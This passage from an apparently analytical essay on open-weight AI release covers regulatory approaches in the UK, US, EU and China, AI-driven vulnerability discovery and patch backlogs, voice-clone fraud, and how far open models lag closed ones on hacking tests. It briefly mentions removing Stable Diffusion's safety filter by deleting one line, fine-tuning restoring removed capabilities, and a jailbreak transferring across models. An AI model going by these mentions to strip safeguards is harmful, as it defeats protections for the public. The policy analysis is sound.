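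Safeguards on a published model also offer little protection. Users could switch off the safety filter on Stable Diffusion by deleting one line of code, so Stability AI later removed inappropriate content from the training data. Seger's group concluded that developers should assess the versions of a model that a malicious user could create. Testers would need to fine-tune the model before release to find out which dangerous abilities fine-tuning could restore or add.

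The group wanted developers to consider staged release or vetted access first, and to publish the weights later if society's defences had improved. They also wanted standards for each part of a model, since the training code and the weights make different things possible. They thought governments would have to enforce safety measures where the stakes were high, through licensing, liability or fines, because companies might skip the assessments or choose friendly assessors. The group had not worked out what each option would cost or whether it would be legal, and called for immediate work on both.

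Some have thought it prudent to assume that the next generation of models might pose extreme risks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives this warning some support. It describes how several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. But failing to rule out a danger is weaker evidence than finding one, and governments had to decide which kind of evidence they needed before acting.

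### Britain's list of practices

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) appeared five days before Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety. It collects practices that leading developers already followed or researchers had suggested. The government described the document as a menu and did not require any of the practices.

The government advised developers to deploy a model in small or reversible ways before doing so in large or irreversible ones. A developer might first use the model internally, then offer it through an API, then connect it to the internet and other tools. Publishing the weights is irreversible. The government added that open models help safety researchers, and that this benefit may sometimes outweigh the risks.

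The advice on APIs is to sort users into tiers. Developers could check identities more strictly when customers want dangerous capabilities, weaker safeguards or a high volume of use. They might reserve fine-tuning, permissive filters and the models most open to misuse for verified people at established companies, non-profits and universities. Customers who lose access should be able to appeal.

Outside evaluators have to fine-tune a model and test it without its safeguards to learn what would happen if the weights became public. The government therefore recommended giving them this deeper access, but through an interface unless they could protect a downloaded copy from theft.

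In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic built tiers of this kind for cybersecurity. The British paper had described the arrangement more than two years earlier, but no British rule required it, and both companies had their own reasons to adopt it.

The government also suggested that developers decide how long to keep records of use and when to give the authorities information about a customer. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) urged Britain to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open models before criminals use these models routinely. Use of an open model leaves no such records with its developer. The report found that most documented criminal use so far had involved closed models, but this may understate the use of open models, because the companies that host closed ones can see and report misuse.

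### The American search for evidence

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to study "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights and to recommend a policy. The order defined dual-use foundation models as those that have at least tens of billions of parameters, can be used for many purposes, and perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Such tasks include helping non-experts make biological weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks and evading human control. The definition also covered models that could easily be modified to perform well at these tasks, and it applied even if the developer had added safeguards.

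The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the department, carried out the work. NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) opened a month of public comment that drew 332 responses. In its response, OpenAI proposed that developers assess catastrophic risk for any model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, open or closed. It would have exempted cheaper models because the tests could take up much of a small developer's budget. OpenAI agreed with Seger's group that anyone testing an open model should try to modify it as an attacker would.

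NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) compared three policies. The government could restrict the release of weights, monitor open models and prepare to act, or accept and promote openness. Under the first policy, it could set up a structured-access regime with rules on who may run a model, fine-tune it or build it into a product. It could also require staged release, or review a model's licence before its developer published the weights.

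NTIA adopted the marginal-risk approach that Kapoor and colleagues had set out, and chose monitoring. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were appropriate at the time or that they never would be. The government could restrict a future class of models if it judged that the risks of making them widely available sufficiently outweighed the benefits. In a fact sheet issued with the report, NTIA (2024) advised against restrictions only for systems that were already available.

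This standard allows release when evidence is missing, which NTIA accepted for several reasons. Restrictions would stop researchers from collecting the missing evidence, and would not remove the risk if other countries kept publishing similar models. Some commenters thought the constitutional right to free speech protected the sharing of weights. A rule limited to models with tens of billions of parameters would also have missed the much smaller models that people use to make sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent.

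Monitoring meant collecting evidence, comparing it with thresholds and acting if a model crossed one. NTIA put off setting the thresholds and admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively.

NTIA also wanted the government to measure how long open models take to match the abilities of closed ones. This delay is close to what Toner later called the adaptation buffer. One organisation that answered NTIA's request estimated the delay at six months to a year, and another at about a year and a half. Meta thought no general estimate was possible.

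The plan is weakest where open models catch up with closed ones. NTIA conceded that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after somebody had developed or released a dangerous model. The Wire China (2026) reports that the open-weight Kimi K3 took first place from Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely watched coding leaderboard within a day of its release in July 2026. That left no warning time for skill at coding web pages. The warning time for biology may have been longer, because skill at coding web pages is a poor guide to knowledge of weapons.

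### From misuse guidance to promotion

While NTIA studied open weights, the National Institute of Standards and Technology drafted voluntary guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1). The first draft, released in July 2024, advised developers to estimate how people might misuse a model, protect its weights from theft, and deploy it only once they had the risk under control. Developers could choose from safeguards that included limits on access, such as vetting users. A second draft in January 2025 emphasized marginal risk more and tried to make the advice workable for developers of open models.

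That same month, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a binding export rule. It mainly concerned chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The rule exempted models whose weights were already public, as well as any closed model trained with less computation than the most powerful open one. The Commerce Department judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open models outweighed their risks.

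An American laboratory with a model above the threshold could therefore have posted the weights online, but might have needed a licence to send them privately to a data centre in Brazil. This makes sense as a way to protect a national lead that a company has chosen to keep secret, but less sense as protection against terrorists, who could download the published weights. The second exemption also meant that one company's open release could exempt other companies' closed models from the control.

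The Trump administration revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the government rescinded the export rule that May, before most of its requirements took effect.

The administration's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, encouraged open-weight models. It let developers choose between open and closed release and imposed no new duties on those who chose open release. The government would help start-ups and universities obtain computing power, and encourage small businesses to adopt open models. The plan also had a geopolitical aim. Open models could become standards in business and research worldwide, and the administration wanted those models to be American. The plan kept some of the monitoring that NTIA had recommended by assigning a Commerce Department centre to evaluate leading models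 for national security risks.

The US government supported open weights but still tried to limit access to closed models. KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The restrictions were later lifted. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* links US moves like this to securitisation, in which officials present an issue as an existential threat that justifies exceptional measures and having fewer people make the decisions. It calls for shared benchmarks and a more accountable process for deciding who gets access.

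### The European exemption and its limit

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Developers of such models must normally write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They are exempt from this requirement if they publish the weights, along with information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share it freely. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

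This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this group. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. In the Act's preamble, lawmakers wrote that early notice is especially important before an open release, because some of these duties may be harder to carry out afterwards.

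The licence condition does little for security, because someone planning an attack would ignore a licence's restrictions. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* notes that Meta's licence for Llama 2 shut out companies with more than 700 million monthly users and forbade people to train other language models on the model's outputs. A licence like that would probably not qualify for the exemption, whereas one with no restrictions would. The exemption is better understood as support for research and small businesses, and the computation threshold as the part of the Act that deals with dangerous models.

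In July 2025 independent experts completed a Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code lists staged access among the possible safeguards for models with systemic risk. A developer could limit an API to vetted users, admit more people as it monitors what they do, or hold back the weights from public download at first. A signatory may choose other measures, but it must not release a model while it judges the systemic risk unacceptable. If the risk becomes unacceptable after release, it may have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer planning an open release needs to be much surer beforehand that the risk will stay acceptable.

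The Code exempts a model from its security commitments if anyone can download a more capable one, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker, closed model. The earlier American export rule used the same reasoning. However, a model that is less capable overall might still be better at a particular task, such as designing toxins.

Bengio and colleagues list Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. Meta refused to sign. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, so it evidently considered the Code compatible with open release.

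### China's draft controls

The day after Kimi K3's release, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", though The Wire China notes that he also warned about AI in the same speech. On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a license. They allowed a month for comments but required companies to register exports of these technologies immediately.

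Under the draft, a developer would need a licence to export the weights or core technology of any model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage and safety. KSL reports that China would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data.

| Rule | Size threshold | Main duty above the threshold | Treatment of open weights |
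|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Test the model, reduce systemic risks and report incidents | The same duties apply |
| US export rule, January to May 2025 | 10²⁶ operations | Obtain a licence to export closed weights | Exempt |
| China's draft, October 2026 | 10²⁶ operations or 2 trillion parameters | Obtain a licence to export weights and core technology | Exempt if already public; automatic licences for open-source work |

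The parameter test matters because Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips. Many of them build models that use only a small part of the network for each task, which saves computation. ChinaTalk lists a Qwen model whose name indicates 2.4 trillion parameters in total and 95 billion in use at a time. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six operations for each active parameter and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. If Alibaba trained this model on 30 trillion tokens, a figure assumed here, the total would be

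6 × 95 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

With all its parameters active, the model would have needed about 4.3 × 10²⁶ operations. It would therefore fall well below China's computation threshold but exceed the parameter threshold and the European threshold. ChinaTalk reports an estimate of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for the largest Chinese training runs, so a computation test alone would have covered no Chinese model released by 20 October. However, developers can choose how many parameters to use and might keep future models just under 2 trillion.

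The draft is less clear about new open releases, because its exemption covers technology that is already public and weights are not public until someone publishes them. ChinaTalk saw a reason for companies to rush to release large models before the rule became final. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes no provision specific to first releases. It does report that the Commerce Ministry would grant automatic licences for exports involved in open-source development, so companies could proceed once they had registered the exports. If that covers first releases, the government would mainly gain advance notice of them.

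The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that China's draft curbs would count running a covered model abroad as an export, though a Chinese company using its own overseas computers might qualify for an automatic licence. The draft distinguishes between models already open to the public, models a Chinese company runs abroad, and technology that is transferred to foreigners, but it does not set up tiers of vetted users.

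The ministries also proposed to ban exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. The Commerce Ministry mentioned AI that can write and modify malicious code by itself, and said that non-state groups might acquire it. The ministries were thus directly concerned about misuse, as well as wanting to protect Chinese technology. The ban would be hard to apply to a general model, because the ability to find software flaws can be used for both attack and defense.

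Chinese companies had begun to hold back some of these abilities by November. According to Ding and Anderson, Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. The reporters present these decisions as following the government's proposal. That is plausible, but Alibaba could also earn more from a model that nobody else can host. The companies also had another reason for caution after the security firm CrowdStrike said in October that attackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

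Z.AI acted in August, so it cannot have been reacting to the October draft. Before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, it carried out security reviews and warned organisations of flaws in their systems. This closely resembles coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The comparison fits here because the organisations had software flaws to patch, although Shevlane and Dafoe had criticised it for AI models in general. The warnings would protect the organisations only against flaws that Z.AI found and they repaired before the release.

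Removing attack skills from a model is less certain to work. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that leaving material that teaches these skills out of the training data balanced cost and effectiveness well, but that no method could remove the risk completely. Anyone with Hy4's weights could try to train the missing skills back in.

### Evidence of Oxford's influence

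The best documentary evidence comes from the United States, where NTIA described structured access both as an existing practice and as a form of regulation. Its notes link to Shevlane's paper on the subject and cite *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* three times. One of those citations supports the technical point that a method of breaking Llama 2's safeguards also worked on closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude.

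But NTIA decided against the policy that the Oxford work was most relevant to. It based its decision on marginal risk, and its notes quote more than a dozen responses that use the idea, including those from Microsoft, Meta and the Partnership on AI. Several of these respondents would have gained from a standard that favours release, though civil society groups also asked for one. Shevlane and Dafoe had also asked what attackers could do without a publication, so the two approaches overlap, but NTIA took its version from the later debate about open models.

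In Britain and the European Union, the evidence of influence is mostly that the policies resemble the research. The UK government credited the ideas it had collected to research institutes, academics, companies and civil society. The reversible steps and trusted users it described are close to what Shevlane proposed, but by 2023 OpenAI had been running an API with similar controls for three years. The EU's Code lists vetted access and delayed publication of weights, which officials and experts could also have learned about from companies such as OpenAI. The AI Act does not cite academic work in support of its rules, so the lack of a reference to Oxford is weak evidence about who influenced its drafters.

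Some of the researchers worked on policy themselves. Seger, Bucknall and Prunkl helped write the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio and colleagues produced under a mandate from governments, and Dafoe and Garfinkel reviewed it informally. The report discusses the offence–defence balance, so the 2020 question had reached an official audience. But it makes no policy recommendations, so it is not evidence that any government changed a rule in response.

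American law is the most likely foreign source for China's draft list, which includes the figure of 10²⁶ operations. Executive Order 14110 used that figure in 2023, and the export rule and a California law used it later. The Chinese ministry said it had referred to international practice when it drafted the list.

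## Can the harms be patched?

Shevlane and Dafoe argued in 2020 that a software maker can often patch a flaw within weeks, while the social habits that AI exploits take far longer to change. By 2026, AI models were finding software flaws faster than people could repair them, so the claim about software needs reexamining.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic has used Claude Mythos Preview and its other models to search for security flaws in open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. One of the flaws they found was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that would have let an attacker forge a security certificate and run a fake bank website that looked genuine. The maintainers had patched the flaw by the time Anthropic described it in May.

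Most findings have not got that far. Six outside security firms try to reproduce the flaws and judge how serious they are, but the models find flaws faster than the firms can review them. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had counted 37,966 possible flaws, of which the firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) preserves the figures for May, which allows a comparison.

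| Date in 2026 | Reported to maintainers | Fixed | Share fixed | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 6% | 1,499 |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had fixed doubled, but the number waiting for a fix tripled. Between the two dates, total reports grew by about 21 a day and total fixes by about three. Anthropic probably sent more reports than that, because its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company removed many duplicates from the November totals.

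Maintainers may be faster than the 12% suggests. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request, and some of these may be false alarms. Maintainers also fix some flaws without announcing it, and they had little time to deal with the newest reports. But even if all 629 fixes came from the 1,862 checked reports, maintainers would have fixed only 34% of those.

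In May, Anthropic reported that severe flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, close to what Shevlane and Dafoe had assumed. But that average could include only finished repairs, and maintainers had by then fixed 75 of the 530 severe flaws reported to them, so it left out the slowest repairs.

Outsiders have questioned Anthropic's numbers. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained in June that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that the company was asking people to trust data they could not check. But Anthropic does publish a ledger with a code computed from the details of each finding, which lets people later confirm that those details have not been changed. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 202 fixes in the ledger after an update in August, compared with the 421 claimed on the dashboard. He also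 found that Claude had rated 91.5% of a group of flaws as high or critical in severity, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

The security firms' confirmation rate of 94.2% also overstates how many findings were useful, because it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. At curl, a widely used program for transferring data, only one of five findings from Mythos was a confirmed vulnerability. Anthropic itself considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of its impact than the number of confirmed flaws.

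### The load on maintainers

OpenSSL, another encryption library, received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receives as many as 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. Just over 400 vulnerability reports in twelve months led to 43 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws. Engineers still had to read the other nine-tenths, and showing that a suspected flaw is harmless can take longer than confirming a real one.

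Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down so that they could design patches, and some projects have temporarily stopped taking security reports. Curl accepted none in July 2026 because its maintainers needed a rest, as Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software* recounts. It had already stopped paying rewards, which had attracted careless and invented reports. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* reports that Google closed its reward programme for open-source flaws to new submissions on 1 October, after a large increase in invalid reports.

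A trial by GitHub and Microsoft suggests that maintainers can fix a much larger share of AI findings when someone else checks them first. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how the two companies reduced thousands of AI findings in six open-source projects to 99 private reports. According to Centrum.cz, there were originally 9,791 findings, and every report came with a proposed fix. Developers had resolved 55 of the 99 by 15 November. Six projects are too few for a fair comparison with Anthropic's 680, but the share resolved was much higher, at 56% compared with 12%. The companies' own specialists had done much of the work that maintainers would otherwise have had to do.

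### What a finished repair costs

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, a paper from May, had predicted this difficulty. They argue that AI makes possible flaws cheap to find, while the people who can check, review and release repairs remain scarce. They divide the cost of a search for flaws into five parts:

C<sub>total</sub> = C<sub>G</sub> + C<sub>V</sub> + C<sub>I</sub> + C<sub>R</sub> + C<sub>T</sub>.

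C<sub>G</sub> is the cost of generating possible flaws, and C<sub>V</sub> is the cost of checking them. C<sub>I</sub> is the cost of showing what an attacker could do with a flaw, and C<sub>R</sub> is the cost of preparing a patch and its tests. C<sub>T</sub> is the cost to maintainers of setting priorities, reviewing the patch and releasing it.

Cheaper searching for vulnerabilities saves less than it seems to, because experts must still check the results. In an early search of the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports, from which Mozilla, Firefox's developer, accepted 22 vulnerabilities. Suppose the search cost $10,000 and an expert paid $175 an hour spent one hour on each report, figures within the ranges that Pesoli and colleagues use. Searching and checking would then cost $29,600, or about $1,345 for each accepted vulnerability. If the search were free, checking alone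 would still cost about $891 for each one, before anyone prepared or released a fix.

Pesoli and colleagues want to measure progress by the number of fixes accepted per hour of maintainers' time. They also think the organisation that finds a flaw should pay to check it and should provide a patch, a test and an explanation of what the patch changes. A maintainer can review one unfamiliar change by hand, but after a hundred of them, there may be nobody who understands how the program behaves.

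Mozilla, which is well equipped to patch its software, used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox 150. It had connected the model to its existing systems for testing, removing duplicates and releasing updates. Its engineers also saw the model repeatedly try an attack method that an earlier design change had blocked. Such a change protects users from flaws nobody has found yet, which reduces the work of fixing them one at a time.

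The paper's evidence comes mainly from rich organisations with good reason to publicise their successes, as its authors acknowledge, and none of the public reports gives the hours maintainers spent. The backlog in Anthropic's later figures fits the paper's argument, though the shortage may ease if AI takes over more of the checking and repair. In three weeks of spring 2026, companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says they were fast largely because they were repairing their own code and did not have to coordinate with volunteers.

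### Getting the patch installed

A user remains exposed until someone installs the patch. Kumari (2026), in *AI makes finding open source flaws easier*, describes how IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat modelled a hypothetical flaw in a component of Java business software. They estimated that it could affect 285,000 applications and take 5.7 million engineering hours to fix, or 20 hours per application. Much of this work would be finding which programs contained the component and testing that they still ran after the update.

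Organisations were falling behind on patching before Mythos Preview existed. The American government keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. In its annual study of security breaches, the telecommunications company Verizon found that organisations had completely fixed 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days, CyberScoop reports. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the study covers incidents up to October 2025, and that attackers now break in through software flaws more often than with stolen passwords. Verizon's researchers blamed the difficulty of keeping up with patches more than AI-assisted attacks, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026).

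The number of patches has since grown. Epoch AI (2026) found that 21 major software organisations published more than 3.5 times as many severe flaws in June 2026 as in the highest month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. FOSS Force's *Fresh Eyes on Old Code* (2026) reports that Microsoft's September update alone fixed about 964 flaws.

Attackers have become faster too, though estimates of their speed differ widely. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, examined 495 flaws that his company, VulnCheck, added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of the year. Attackers had used 23.43% of them on or before the day of publication. The median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025 but still seemingly long enough for a 43-day repair. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the mean time to exploitation at about minus seven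 days, which means attacks routinely begin before the patch is out. The two figures use different samples and starting points, and a few flaws exploited long before a patch can pull a mean below zero without moving the median much.

AI may also weaken coordinated disclosure by revealing flaws early. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit. For example, an agent might notice a small code change in an open-source project and work out which weakness the change repairs, days before users receive the new version. Keeping the announcement secret would then protect fewer users.

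So far, attacks have not increased as quickly as published flaws. Garrity found that published flaws rose by 45% from the previous half-year, while newly exploited flaws rose by 10%. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI, or 1.3%, close to the rate for all flaws. He concluded that better models were more likely to help defenders than attackers, and that people had exaggerated the danger. It is early to be so confident, because attackers sometimes start exploiting a flaw months or years after its publication.

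### The break-even example again

The hypothetical software flaw from the earlier calculation shows how these pressures affect the case for publication. There, p is the share of attackers who can use the flaw before publication, q is the share who can use it afterwards, and d is the share of harm that the resulting defences remove.

| Assumption | p | q | d | Break-even value of d | Harm before | Harm after |
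|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 60 | 18 |
| Patches remove only a quarter of the harm | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 60 | 67.5 |
| More attackers also find the flaw themselves | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 80 | 67.5 |

Weak patching alone makes publication harmful. If AI also helps more attackers find the flaw for themselves, publication becomes worthwhile again, because secrecy then protects fewer people. Defenders suffer the same 67.5 units of harm after publication in both cases, so publication looks better in the last row only because harm without it has risen.

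Verizon's 26% is the nearest available figure for d, but it counts only completed repairs. A company that patches its most exposed computers first may prevent most of the harm long before it finishes patching. To estimate d, someone would have to measure how much damage attackers did to patched and unpatched organisations, and how much of the patching happened because of the publication.

Estimating p would require data on how often attackers independently find a flaw that defenders already know about. Garrity's figure of 23.43% shows that someone had used those flaws by the day of publication, but not what share of attackers could have. It also leaves out flaws that nobody exploited. A better test would be to give several AI systems the same code and record how often they find the same flaws. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported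 them, which hints at such overlap.

The value of q depends on how many attackers start using a flaw once its details are public. Rapid7 (2026) found confirmed exploitation of 146 newly disclosed severe flaws in 2025, up from 71 a year earlier. This is a count of flaws, so it does not show how many attackers could use each one.

So far, the evidence is better for a low d than for a high p. The share of exploited flaws that attackers had used by the day of publication fell from 28.93% in 2025 to 23.43% in early 2026. If AI were helping many more attackers find flaws first, we would expect that share to rise. Recorded Future (2026) likewise found that most AI-enabled attacks in the first half of the year added to familiar methods. If this continues, the second row of the table is a better warning than the third.

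### Voices and written text

Shevlane and Dafoe based their example of a social weakness on a real fraud, in which criminals used generated speech to imitate a company's chief executive by phone. A detector might have recognised the voice as artificial, but someone would have had to monitor the company's calls, pay for the computing and deal with the genuine calls it flagged by mistake.

False alarms would be as much of a problem here as for OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, because fraudulent calls are rare. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 calls a day, ten of them in cloned voices, and its detector catches 95% of clones while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine callers. It will flag about 1,000 honest customers and nine or ten fraudsters. The bank could not reasonably refuse service to everyone flagged, but its staff could ask them for further proof of identity. A grandmother answering the phone at home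 would have to check the caller's identity herself.

Fraudsters can also use a text detector to help evade it, as OpenAI conceded when it published one for GPT-2. The Grover team ran its generated articles through a detector and kept only those that passed. These were harder to detect until the team retrained the detector on many of them. A spammer with a copy of the detector could select messages in the same way.

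Deception by telephone appears to work well. According to Passwork, a password-management company, Verizon found that phishing by voice and text message produced click rates about 40% higher than phishing by email. Pretexting, in which an attacker invents a story to win the victim's trust, was involved in 6% of breaches. These figures combine deception by humans and by AI and do not measure victims' financial losses, so they cannot be used to estimate how much harm voice cloning has added.

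In a call-back check, an employee who receives an urgent phone request for money hangs up and calls the person who supposedly made it, using a number the company already has. The employee does not have to judge whether the voice is real, so the check works equally well against a human impersonator and a cloned voice, and better cloning software does not defeat it. But the check takes time, and an employee may be reluctant to hang up on someone who sounds like the chief executive.

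Call-back checks would need wide adoption to change the result for voice imitation. In that example, publishing the method reduces harm only if new defences remove more than 67% of the harm that would otherwise follow. If 60% of the likely victims adopt call-backs and follow the rule in four cases out of five, the checks stop at most 48% of the fraud, and harm still rises from 30 to about 47. With the same discipline, 83% of likely victims would have to adopt the checks to keep harm at 30. These figures assume that fraudsters keep choosing victims as before, but they would have good reason to look for people who do not call back. Pesoli and colleagues describe the same behaviour among hackers, who choose the cheapest reliable way in.

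A camera or an AI service can add a provenance mark to a file, either a signed record of the file's origin or a hidden signal that software can recognise. These marks can help a newspaper check a photograph, but they do less against voice fraud, because an ordinary telephone call does not display the signed record and someone running an open-weight voice model can leave out the hidden signal. A listener can infer very little from a missing mark until nearly all genuine recordings carry one, so early adopters gain little protection.

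Some institutions can stop the fraud at a later stage. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview helped a bank in Project Glasswing detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker took over a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. A bank can watch for unusual payments without hearing the call that led to them, so defenders need not wait for every customer to become suspicious of familiar voices. One success does not show how much money such monitoring saves.

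### Defences against disease

A biological defence can take much longer than a delayed software patch. Scientists have to identify the agent, develop a vaccine or treatment and test it on people, and then manufacturers have to produce enough of it. Amodei expected this to take years even in the best case.

### Who has to make the repair

The contrast that Shevlane and Dafoe drew in 2020 between repairing software and changing social habits has narrowed in one respect. Software repair now often has to wait for overworked people, as changes to social habits always did. But unlike a cautious habit, a finished software patch can be copied almost for free, and it closes the flaw on every computer where someone installs it.

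The division between software and society has also become a poorer guide to which harms people can repair quickly. Centralisation, another factor in Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, now explains more of the evidence. It concerns whether one organisation can impose a solution or many people must act separately. Mozilla can repair Firefox and send the new version to its users, and a bank can decide to confirm every large transfer by telephone. But if a flaw is in a library used in thousands of business programs, thousands of owners must act, and some do not know they have the library. For months after publication, such a flaw may resemble voice fraud more than the quickly patched software of the 2020 argument.

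## Would attackers obtain the capability anyway?

Withholding a model protects people only from attackers who cannot get the same capability elsewhere. Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "counterfactual possession" for cases where attackers would have the capability anyway. The most likely other source is an open-weight model from another developer, so researchers have tried to measure how long open models take to catch up with closed ones.

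### The lag between open and closed models

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The time since that date, called the lag, averaged four months. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

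The scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculates them many times from random samples of the test results. It counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5% of the recalculations, which is a generous rule. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). On its score alone, K2.6 was at least five months behind, though Epoch's rule might still count it as having caught up with Gemini 3 Pro. If Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag would be six months. The choice of rule makes more difference than the reported change from three months to four.

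Epoch thinks its figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, perhaps because open-model developers work harder at raising public scores. Companies also keep some of their best models to themselves, and Epoch can't score a model without enough public results.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how far two Chinese open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking skill. The two were GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. The institute first gave each model five attempts at each of 70 separate tasks in areas such as cryptography and attacks on websites. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

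The institute also built The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A model has to complete a 32-step attack, which the institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking even when it came out. On this test, V4-Pro therefore trails the best closed models by more than the institute's headline figure of four to seven months.

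The institute had found that open models released between January and September 2025 lagged by six to ten months, so the gap seemed to have narrowed. But GLM-5.2 had only caught up with closed models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps the institute had seen. The institute warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match those jumps. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

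| What the test measured | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | The best on each day, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| General ability | The best on each day, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| Hacking | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

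The lag also varies between skills within one model. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 similar to a closed model from December 2025 in general ability, but to one from February 2026 in hacking. An attacker who wanted help with hacking therefore had to wait about two months less than the lag in general ability suggests.

### Test scores and usable harm

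Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It offered the model through its own servers at once and published the weights eleven days later. K3 was strong at coding but much weaker at hacking. Two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

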